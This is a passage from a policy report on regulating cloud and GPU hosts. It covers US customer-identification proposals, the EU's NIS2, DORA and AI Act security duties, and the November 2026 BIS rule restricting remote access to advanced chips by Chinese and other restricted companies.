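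The constitutional position is more favourable to the government, though not entirely. In the 1970s the Supreme Court upheld reporting duties for banks and ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect customers' ordinary bank records. A cloud customer's name and card number look much like those records. In 2018, however, the Court required a warrant for a week of a phone's location history, even though a phone company held it. A two-year log of when and from where someone administered a server is closer to that location history. In 2015 the Court also struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest an inspection beforehand.

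Foreigners abroad generally have weak Fourth Amendment claims, so the constitutional objection is strongest for Americans. Americans would avoid the full checks, but only after giving the provider enough information to show that they were American.

The identity data that providers collect could also be stolen. CDT warned that holding it would make providers attractive targets, and *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, raised similar risks for customers. SemiAnalysis's tests have strengthened this objection. A provider that can't keep its customers' data separate shouldn't hold copies of their passports, and one neocloud in the tests exposed every tenant's logs through a monitoring dashboard.

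The proposal partly addresses this. Providers would have to restrict access to the records and protect them, for example with encryption. They could keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy. A stricter version could require them to delete any copy after checking it.

### Cost to small providers

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of businesses. The Department's own estimates give some idea of the burden. They put the annual cost to the whole industry between about $271,000 and $171.7 million, depending mostly on whether the rule covered 25 companies or 1,837. The higher figure counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

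Per company, the Department's low estimates add up to about $12,000 a year for a provider without foreign resellers, and its high estimates to about $97,000 for a provider with them. At a 10% profit margin, $97,000 is the entire profit on $970,000 of revenue. By that measure, the rule would endanger only very small companies, far smaller than those a FedRAMP High requirement would threaten.

But the estimates are probably too low. They assume at most 1,000 new foreign accounts per company each year. At $39 each, a million foreign accounts would cost $39 million. The estimates also leave out the work of establishing that other customers are American, and the sales lost when customers give up halfway through a check.

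The Department considered exempting small companies but decided against it, reasoning that hackers could use even a small unregulated provider to mount attacks. That is a sound argument against a general exemption, since a hacker needs only one server. The proposal does let resellers in the United States adopt the programme of the provider they buy from, so they need not design their own. A shared identity service would save them more work and reduce the number of companies holding identity documents.

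### Customers who leave or lie

Hackers might also pass the checks with false identities. In 2021 some commenters told the Department that hackers were skilled enough to avoid identity verification, and ITIF expected the measures to be ineffective. These objections are partly right, because a state-backed group can set up a convincing company. But a false identity takes time and money to create, and an attacker who has to discard it after each operation can no longer change servers so easily. Payment records and internet addresses can also help investigators when the name is false.

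Other commenters expected foreign customers to move to foreign clouds for fear of special measures. ITIF similarly complained about the effect on American providers' competitiveness, and Egan and Heim accepted that a scheme run by only one country could push privacy-conscious customers towards places with weaker rules. In the worst case, honest customers would leave because they dislike the questions, and the hackers who stayed would give false answers. The proposal makes the rules harder to avoid by binding foreign resellers of American services, but it can't bind a foreign company that owns its own machines.

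In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported identifying customers despite its limits. But they wanted the Department to delay the rule's AI-training provisions until allies had adopted matching rules.

There is good reason to treat hackers and AI developers differently. A hacker attacking American companies benefits from using an American server because its traffic looks less suspicious to the victim, so driving the hacker abroad is a partial success. A developer training a model gains no such advantage from servers in the United States and can move to any country with enough chips.

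## European law on cloud hosts and on the developers who use them

The American proposals of 2024 never became law, but the European Union already has a minimum security standard for cloud companies in NIS2, a 2022 law that binds hosts directly. The EU's AI Act instead makes developers responsible for the security of their most capable models and leaves them to impose conditions on their hosts by contract. A developer can demand far more of a host than NIS2 does, but only while the developer has weights to protect.

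### Which hosts NIS2 covers

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), or NIS2, lists cloud computing and data-centre services among its sectors of high criticality, alongside energy and banking. It defines a cloud service as one that lets customers remotely access and administer, on demand, a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Renting out GPUs by the hour clearly fits. Selling answers from a ready-made model probably fits too, because the directive's preamble treats software sold as a service as a kind of cloud computing. A model host could object that its customers don't administer any computing resources.

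NIS2 generally exempts small companies. Under the EU's standard definition, a company with fewer than 50 staff is small unless its annual turnover and its balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A GPU host with only ten employees could exceed both limits and fall under NIS2. At an assumed €2.30 per GPU-hour, 500 GPUs in constant use bring in about €10 million a year. If each GPU and its share of the server cost €30,000, the hardware is worth €15 million when new. With about 2,500 GPUs, the company would also exceed the ceilings for medium-sized companies (€50 million in turnover and €43 million on the balance sheet) and enter the directive's stricter class.

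The same test exempts some fairly large sellers. A host with 40 employees and €20 million in revenue that rents all its GPUs by the hour might have only €3 million on its balance sheet, and would then count as small. Splitting a company into smaller ones doesn't normally qualify it for the exemption, because the definition adds together the figures of linked companies.

Governments can apply the law to a small company if, for example, it is the country's only provider of an essential service or its failure could endanger public safety. These exceptions concern the harm from a service breaking down, so they don't fit a small host whose open-weight model works normally and helps someone write malware.

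### One regulator for each company

A cloud company that operates in several EU countries answers to only one of them, the country of its main establishment, which is where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, its main establishment is in the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, the one where it has the most employees. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* explains that the legislators chose a single regulator because these companies' services cross borders.

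A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries where it offers services, and that country then has jurisdiction over the company. If it does not appoint one, any EU country where it provides services can take legal action against it.

Companies must also register their names, contact details, internet address ranges and the countries they serve. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses this information to keep a register of cloud and data-centre companies. Commercial counts of GPU suppliers differ by hundreds, so a reliable register would be useful. But it depends on companies submitting their own details, and the most careless ones are probably the least likely to do so.

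### What a covered host must do

NIS2 requires security measures proportionate to a company's risks and size. The minimum measures include staff vetting, access control, backups and the security of direct suppliers. Managers must approve the measures and take training, and member states must ensure that managers can be held liable for violations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the technical details for cloud and data-centre companies, among others. It draws on international standards such as ISO 27001 and shares the main weakness of ISO 27001 certification. For example, it requires companies to apply security patches within a reasonable time but doesn't give a number of days. Running software more than two years out of date, as SemiAnalysis found one neocloud doing, would breach this requirement on any sensible reading. It is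 harder to judge whether a missing network key would breach the regulation, because companies must run regular security tests but have some freedom to decide what to test.

A company too small to meet a requirement can use another measure that serves the same purpose. If it has too few staff to separate conflicting duties, for example, it can keep more detailed logs or have managers supervise the work more closely. Some requirements apply only where appropriate or feasible, and a company that skips one of these must record its reasons. This flexibility helps small hosts, but it makes breaches harder to prove than under the American conditions for approved data centres, which set specific rules such as a ban on windows in server areas.

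After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) explains that, for digital companies, an incident can be significant if a service is down for 20 or 30 minutes, or if a suspected attack compromises the confidentiality of data. Theft of a customer's model weights would very likely count as significant.

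NIS2 requires companies that register internet domain names, whatever their size, to collect each customer's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying them. It doesn't require cloud companies to check who their customers are. A similar duty for hosts would need new legislation, but the rule for domain names would be a precedent.

### Inspections and fines

NIS2 classifies large cloud companies as "essential" and medium-sized ones as "important". Regulators can subject an essential company to random checks and regular audits even when there is no sign of a problem. They normally act against an important company only after receiving evidence or an indication that it has broken the rules. Most neoclouds covered by the directive probably fall into their class because of their hardware rather than their staff, so a host could move into the stricter class by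 buying another thousand GPUs.

In both classes, regulators can inspect sites, scan systems for weaknesses and order independent audits, usually at the company's expense. A scan or audit could find a tenant-isolation fault, but if the company is classed as important, someone would usually have to suspect the fault first. Reports like SemiAnalysis's could raise that suspicion if they named the provider.

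The European Union requires member states to set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies classed as "essential". For "important" companies, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. An important host with €20 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to 35% of its turnover, while an essential hyperscaler with €100 billion could be fined up to 2%. Regulators must consider the circumstances, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a small host would pay.

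If an essential company ignores orders, regulators can also suspend a certification or authorisation that it needs, or seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. The directive doesn't require member states to give regulators these two powers over important companies.

### How far member states have got

A directive doesn't impose duties on private companies until member states write it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 17 October 2024. The European Commission sent formal letters to 23 of the 27 member states for missing it, and only six had passed their laws by January 2025, according to The Record. The Commission's technical regulation applies directly, but national authorities handle supervision and fines.

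Mondaq's *Eight European Cyber Priorities For Legal Counsel And CISOs In 2026* reported in January 2026 that Germany's law had recently taken effect, and forecast that regulators would start active supervision that year. In July the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial penalties, according to Hunton's *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays* (2026).

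The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers about 8,100 organisations. In France, the National Assembly passed its bill on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, but a joint committee of both chambers still had to agree on a final text, as ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reported. The head of France's cybersecurity agency plans to start with guidance and increase sanctions gradually, aiming for full compliance by the end of 2028, according to Boursorama's *Les députés adoptent le projet de loi cybersécurité*.

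Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) reported that Ireland's cabinet had so far only approved publication of a bill. The delay matters for other countries too, because Microsoft and Google both sell cloud services in Europe through Irish companies. If a cloud company's main establishment is in Ireland, its customers in Germany depend on the Irish regulator, even though Germany has passed its own law.

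### Suppliers that banks depend on

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets stricter rules for finance. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Laws And Regulations EU Cybersecurity Regulatory Landscape* notes that it covers financial firms and their critical technology suppliers, and has applied in full since 17 January 2025. As an EU regulation, it applies without national implementing laws.

DORA reaches ordinary suppliers through contracts. A bank that uses a cloud company for an important function must secure the right to inspect it and must plan how to leave if the service fails. These requirements apply even when the supplier is small. A neocloud with five employees can refuse the terms, but the bank must then find another supplier.

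The EU's three financial supervisory authorities also decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the data-centre company Equinix. The list didn't include any neoclouds.

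One of the three authorities then oversees each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect sites and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs an investigation faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. A supplier that ignores a recommendation doesn't face this penalty, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using it.

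A supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being named critical, or financial firms may no longer use it. It doesn't have to move its data centres to Europe. The subsidiary gives supervisors a company they can deal with, and the risk of losing every bank in the EU gives the supplier a strong reason to cooperate. Most customers of open-weight models can escape such a rule by switching to an unregulated host, which banks can't easily do.

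In July 2026 the European Central Bank told large banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-assisted hacking, with faster patching among the priorities, according to Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026). Banks will probably ask their cloud suppliers to patch faster too.

### The AI Act's duty on developers

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk. The developer has this duty even when a compute provider owns the infrastructure, so the Commission can't use it to fine a compute provider that left a server exposed. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,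 whichever is higher.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework for managing risks. Under the Code, each developer specifies which attackers its security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. This approach is closer to RAND's security levels than to NIS2's list of measures, although the Code leaves developers considerable room to choose their own security goal.

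Several of the Code's measures depend on the host. The developer should know every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them, and control physical access to the machines. It should vet people who could access the weights and have outsiders test its defences. A developer that rents a neocloud's machines can handle the encryption itself, but it needs the neocloud's agreement to inspect the building or vet the technicians.

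The security commitment ends when a developer publishes the weights. The Code also exempts a closed model if a more capable one can be downloaded. This exemption is reasonable where the concern is theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a worse model. But as open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed models, and fewer hosts face any pressure from developers over security.

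### What reaches a host by contract

A contract can apply to the weights in any country where they are hosted. It can also be far more specific than a law, as when frontier developers limit a neocloud's staff to read-only access. The terms depend on bargaining power, and a developer that needs scarce GPUs may have to accept a hyperscaler's standard contract.

The developer also has to know what it wants from its hosts. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored written commitments, not practice, so a developer with a vague framework may still have strict contracts. But a regulator who reads only the framework often can't tell what the developer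 has promised, let alone what it requires of its hosts.

Outside audits could help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' security, including protection against model theft. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its computing hardware. If an auditor has to inspect the place where the weights are stored, the developer will need to write a right of access into its contracts with hosts. Two of the paper's four audit levels aren't yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

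US state laws on frontier developers also do not cover the companies that host their models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of fines by committing to less. Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers.

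| | NIS2 | DORA | AI Act's security duty | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with direct duties | Cloud and data-centre companies above a size limit | Financial firms and critical suppliers | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| What a host must do | Take security measures and report incidents | Meet contract terms; accept oversight if critical | Meet the developer's contract terms | Meet the developer's contract terms |
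| Who can act against a host | A national regulator | The bank, or supervisors if the host is critical | The developer | The developer |
| Host of a published model | Covered if large enough | Covered if it serves financial firms | No duty to secure the weights | No duty to secure the weights |

### Pending changes and the United Kingdom

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 that would make compliance easier, along with a wider cybersecurity package, as The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures* reported. The package included a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict equipment from high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. Such restrictions could affect hosts that use Chinese chips or network equipment. The Commission must also review NIS2 by October 2027 and consider in its report whether company size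 is a suitable test.

The Commission announced a separate Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, mainly to expand Europe's data-centre capacity. The added capacity could give customers a regulated alternative to foreign hosts, even if the law added no security duties.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept an older version of the EU's rules, which covers cloud services but exempts small companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. One megawatt can power roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. Electrical capacity is a better test than staff numbers for GPU hosts, because it rises with the number of chips and is hard to hide. The bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, even if they would otherwise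 be too small to be covered.

### A 40-person neocloud outside the EU

Suppose a neocloud with no office in the EU has 40 employees, owns 1,000 GPUs and earns €20 million a year. It runs an open-weight model and charges European customers in euros.

NIS2 covers the company because its turnover and hardware make it medium-sized, even though its staff numbers suggest that it is exempt. It must therefore register, take the required security measures, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services. It can choose which one, including a country that has a lenient regulator or hasn't passed its NIS2 law yet.

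If a cloud host based outside the EU doesn't appoint a representative there, NIS2 lets any EU country where it provides services take legal action against it. But collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe is harder than winning the case. Regulators can't inspect a foreign site without cooperation from abroad, and NIS2 doesn't require member states to give them the power to block a foreign service. A regulator could publicise the violation, but that would affect the company only if its customers cared.

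Customers have more influence. A hospital covered by NIS2 must consider the security of its direct suppliers, and would have good reason to drop a host that refused to answer its questions. A bank would insist on DORA's contract terms. Any business that sends personal data to the host would need a contract under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has no general exemption for small processors. But a start-up that is too small for NIS2 and sends no personal data may not ask about security. If a customer buys through a router, its direct supplier is the router, and the host may not know that it has European users.

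The AI Act's security duty doesn't apply to the neocloud, because it didn't develop the model. The duty could apply if the neocloud changed the model enough to become the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that generally happens when the changes take more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

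None of these duties requires the neocloud to identify its users or refuse dangerous requests, so they do little about misuse. The November 2026 US rule on renting out chips could also apply to the company because of its hardware.

### What compliance costs

When it proposed NIS2 in 2020, the Commission estimated that newly covered companies would need to spend at most 22% more on computer security in the first years. If the neocloud above spends 2% of its revenue on security, or €400,000 a year, a 22% increase costs it €88,000. At a 10% margin, that is about 4% of its profit, so the increase wouldn't force it to close.

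The estimate is least reliable for the worst hosts, because a company that spends almost nothing on security must raise that spending by much more than 22% to reach an adequate level. The size limit exempts many of the small companies that fixed costs would ruin, but it also leaves their customers unprotected.

Some French politicians still worry about small businesses. During the Assembly's debate, Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative member, warned that protecting companies must not mean suffocating them. Éric Bothorel, one of the members responsible for the bill, said that many companies had started preparing before it passed. Companies that expect inspections are evidently willing to spend money early, but this is weak evidence of how hosts that expect none would behave.

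It is too early to judge how many suppliers NIS2 will drive out of the European market, because several countries passed their laws late and regulators have only begun to enforce them. A foreign host that finds the duties too expensive may not need to leave, because it can keep selling to Europeans without appointing a representative, and its main risk is a fine that is hard to collect.

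## The US rule of November 2026 on renting out chips

The United States has more leverage over foreign hosts than the European Union does, because most of these hosts want to keep buying chips that fall under American export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses that leverage to restrict whom data centres abroad may serve. It took effect as an interim final rule on 19 November 2026, so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

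The rule mainly targets China. To enforce it, BIS requires chip sellers and data centres to find out who uses the computing power. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have given this task to American cloud companies.

### How Chinese companies came to rent what they couldn't buy

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule wasn't explicit about whether this covered a data centre elsewhere that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese company. BIS's decision in 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left the question open. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared able to rent them in a neighbouring country.

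Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, so the import figures overstate the size of the rental business.

The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in June 2025. A Chinese company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and its engineers flew in with the training data on hard drives. The company had first signed the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity instead, and the company registered one.

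The audits led to a different name on the contract, but the same company kept using the same kind of machines. One case can't show how common this was, but it does show how little a supplier learns by checking only its direct customer. BIS wrote much of the new rule to cover more than the direct customer.

### What now needs a licence

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre provides large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore or London, also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

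If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this applies even if the chips stay in the same building under the same operator. An operator that had no part in importing the chips can still be liable, and WilmerHale finds no exception for American companies that run data centres abroad.

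A server maker also can't escape export controls by assembling a server abroad if it knows that the server will go to a prohibited use. The usual *de minimis* rule can exempt a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but it doesn't apply in this case.

BIS will decide applications to rent out chips case by case. It refuses most direct sales to restricted companies by default, according to Katten. A data centre therefore has some chance of getting permission to rent out chips that its Chinese customer would probably not be allowed to buy.

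### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement starts when restricted companies have access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' processing performance. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the threshold and 758 exceed it. Newer chips reach it much sooner, as the National Law Review's estimates show:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
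|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for low-volume orders, but that rule limited how much a customer could buy, whereas this one limits how much of a data centre's capacity restricted companies can use. A data centre in Germany with 50,000 H100s needs no licence under this control if all its customers are European.

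A threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, is low for training. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 758 H100s perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year and would need more than ten years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup>. BIS has set the threshold well below the size of the largest training projects, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under it by splitting a run between two or three suppliers.

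The same threshold allows ample computing power for a company that only wants to run a finished model. With 757 H100s, the company could fill 94 servers of eight GPUs each, and many published models are small enough for each server to hold its own copy.

TPP measures how fast chips compute, not how long a customer rents them. On a literal reading, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one afternoon exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 all year doesn't, although the second does far more computing. But a provider can check how much a customer is renting at any moment from its order book, without adding up months of bills as it would under Egan and Heim's proposal.

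An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's access over several of its sites, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centers". These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system, and a digital link is enough to count. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted companies from the rest.

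### Customers' customers

The rule also looks behind the company that signs the rental contract. A data centre may be serving a restricted company if its direct customer, from an unrestricted country, does any of the following for that company:

- trains AI models for it
- takes part in training them
- provides it with models.

The last of these could affect many model hosts. Suppose a host in Japan rents 800 H100s from a data centre, runs an open-weight model on them and sells answers to businesses, some of them Chinese. The data centre would need to know about those businesses, because the host provides a model to them. It is unclear how much of the host's capacity would then count. The host is probably far below the threshold if only the share that serves Chinese companies counts, but if all 800 chips count, the data centre could need a licence because of a handful of Chinese customers.

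BIS expects a chip seller to get information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The seller can't protect itself by not asking. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller must clear up the doubt before it ships. Otherwise BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use.

This presumption would have made the Malaysian arrangement of 2025 harder to maintain. Three hundred servers with eight GPUs each hold 2,400 chips, about three times the threshold if the chips were H100s. A data centre that reported only the name of its Malaysian customer wouldn't have answered the question about ownership. If the customer hid its owner behind an offshore company, the seller would have had to stop or apply for a licence. A convincing false answer might still have worked, but in this case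 the data centre knew who its customer was and would have been breaking the rule itself.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers also have to notify recipients when a shipment needs no licence. The supplier must tell the recipient that a licence will be necessary if the recipient later provides computing power above the threshold to restricted companies. A data centre that receives this notice would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

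### Six hundred chips for one company and three hundred for another

Suppose a provider in Japan rents 600 H100s to one Chinese company and another 300 to a reseller, which passes them on to a second Chinese company with a different owner. The first company has access to about 9.5 million TPP and the second to about 4.7 million. Neither exceeds 12 million, but together they have about 14.2 million.

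| How the access counts | Aggregate TPP | Licence under the new control |
|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | 9.5 million and 4.7 million | Not needed |
| Both together, at one site or at linked sites | 14.2 million | Needed |
| Both together, but at two sites with no link | 9.5 million and 4.7 million | Not needed |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether a provider must add together the computing power it supplies to separate restricted customers. BIS's explanation supports both readings, since BIS refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" and in another to access for "an entity". WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, which fits separate counting better, although a cautious operator could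 also add the groups together.

BIS's stated purpose, to stop restricted companies from training advanced models, gives some support to counting each customer's chips separately. Two unrelated companies with 600 and 300 chips can't train a larger model unless they work together. But separate counting would also let a data centre rent 700 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies, or 14,000 in all, without a licence. That would make the rule rather weak against large-scale renting to China, so a provider would be unwise to rely on separate counting before BIS explains what it meant.

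The reseller makes the provider's position worse, because the provider knows about the 600 chips but may not know who uses the reseller's 300. If the rule counts restricted companies separately, this hardly matters, because a reseller with only 300 H100s can't supply anyone with more than 4.7 million TPP. If the rule counts them together, whether the provider needs a licence depends on a customer it has never dealt with. If the reseller won't name that customer, the provider can't give its own chip supplier a satisfactory answer.

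A small provider may need a licence under an older control, however the new threshold is read. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing power. If the provider owns 1,000 H100s, the first company uses 60% of them, so the provider needs a licence. If it owns 5,000, the company uses only 12%, and the older control does not require one.

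To be safe under the new control, the provider could take back 143 chips, leaving the two companies with a combined 757. At $2.50 an hour each, the 143 chips bring in about $3.1 million a year. The provider would lose little of this if other customers were waiting for GPUs, as SemiAnalysis reported they were in September 2026. If demand were weak, it might prefer to keep the two customers and hope that the lenient reading applies.

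### Recommender systems and the February deadline

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. A provider can rent any number of chips to a Chinese company solely for this purpose if the supplier files a report with BIS. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify.

The word "alone" will be hard to enforce. The same chips can rank videos by day and train a language model at night, and a compute provider can rely only on a written promise and outside signs such as power use. Katten also points out that the rule contradicts itself. Under the introduction, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, while the exception itself appears to exempt them.

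Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. An application that BIS is still considering on that date won't be enough. Data centres that carry on without a licence face "future export restrictions".

BIS didn't define "significant volume", though it presumably meant the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale notes that BIS also didn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that bought all its chips in 2024 and hasn't changed its customers since might argue that it hasn't exported or transferred anything, but the sanction would still hurt any operator that plans to buy more chips.

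### Five countries where the first chip needs a licence

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will divert them. This requirement has no 12 million TPP threshold and applies whatever the chips will be used for. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

A company with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, is exempt from the country licence if its supplier reports to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the buyer and its ultimate parent, any further end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption covers no other licence, so the company still needs one if it rents too many of the chips to a Chinese customer.

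The exemption gives American hyperscalers a clear advantage in these countries. Microsoft can equip a site in Malaysia while its supplier files monthly reports, but a Malaysian neocloud has to wait for BIS to approve each purchase or series of purchases. The delay could matter more than the paperwork, because a small provider can lose a waiting customer to a competitor that has chips. BIS will consider the effect on US security, as well as two factors a small provider can't improve: the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

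Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates require a licence unless every company in the transaction is approved. That matches the list BIS drew up for the Emirates in July.

### How the rule reaches small hosts

BIS can reach small hosts without a list of hosts, because whenever a data centre buys new chips, the seller has to ask the questions.

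Companies then pass these questions on to their own customers. Katten recommends that data centres write bans on restricted use and resale into their contracts, along with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A ten-person model host renting 50 GPUs may find such terms in its contract even if it has never dealt with BIS. If it sells through a router, it will have to ask the router who the users are, or at least obtain a promise that none of them belongs to a restricted company. These are again passed-down duties, but here they start with the chip seller and pass through several companies.

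A small data centre can satisfy its supplier more easily. If it owns 200 H100s and has no links to other sites, it can't provide 12 million TPP to anyone. Its size should therefore be enough to show that it is below the new threshold, although the older control on main users could still apply. But large sellers may send every buyer the same questionnaire because that is simpler than judging each case. The burden on small hosts will depend heavily on this practice, which BIS doesn't control.

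Like the earlier export conditions, the rule gives less leverage over hosts that have stopped buying chips. It still applies to the chips they have, and BIS can notify them individually that they need a licence, but they no longer have to satisfy a seller. Used chips are sold through small dealers, who are also bound by the rule but are harder to monitor than Nvidia or a large server maker.

### What the rule leaves out

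The rule only requires a data centre to know who its customers are and stay within the limits on restricted ones. It sets no general standard of security or safety. A data centre could run software two years out of date and leave its management network open to every tenant, as some providers in SemiAnalysis's tests did, and still comply.

The rule also doesn't address most misuse. A criminal from an unrestricted country can rent as many chips as he can pay for. Even a Chinese company may rent up to 757 H100s for almost any purpose, at least if the provider has no other restricted customers and the company isn't the main user. The check covers ownership and nationality, which are poor guides to whether someone intends to write malware with a published model.

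The rule doesn't cover renting out chips installed in the United States, because those chips haven't left the country, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company might therefore lawfully rent a cluster in Texas when renting the same cluster in Malaysia would now require a licence. American authorities can watch and raid a building in Texas more easily, which may be one reason to worry less about it. But the 2024 proposal never took effect, so the American provider has no general duty to identify that customer.

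The rule could even make data slightly less safe, for the reason critics of the 2024 proposal gave. Data centres will collect confidential ownership records and customer lists to answer their suppliers, but BIS attached no requirements like those in the 2024 proposal for protecting this information.

### Whether BIS had the power

For years BIS told cloud companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations. It reasoned that a cloud company ships nothing to the user, who receives only the results of a computation. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to this widely cited guidance.

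BIS's main answer is that it still regulates the chips. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product, and a seller who knows of a forbidden use must apply for a licence. BIS treats renting to a Chinese company as one such use. This argument is fairly strong for new chip sales, but weaker for a foreign company that lawfully bought its chips years ago and now needs American permission to sign a customer. In that case, the only thing being sold is the service that BIS used to call exempt.

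BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against its case. The bill would extend the export control law to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it hasn't become law. Critics can ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant this power if it already had it. However, an agency may ask for a clearer law without admitting that the old one is insufficient.

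BIS maintains that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where a restricted company receives the chips. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable. BIS advises companies that broke the control to report themselves, and Katten recommends that they talk to a lawyer first. A data centre that read the old guidance, took legal advice and rented most of its chips to a Chinese company now has to decide whether to report something it believed was lawful.

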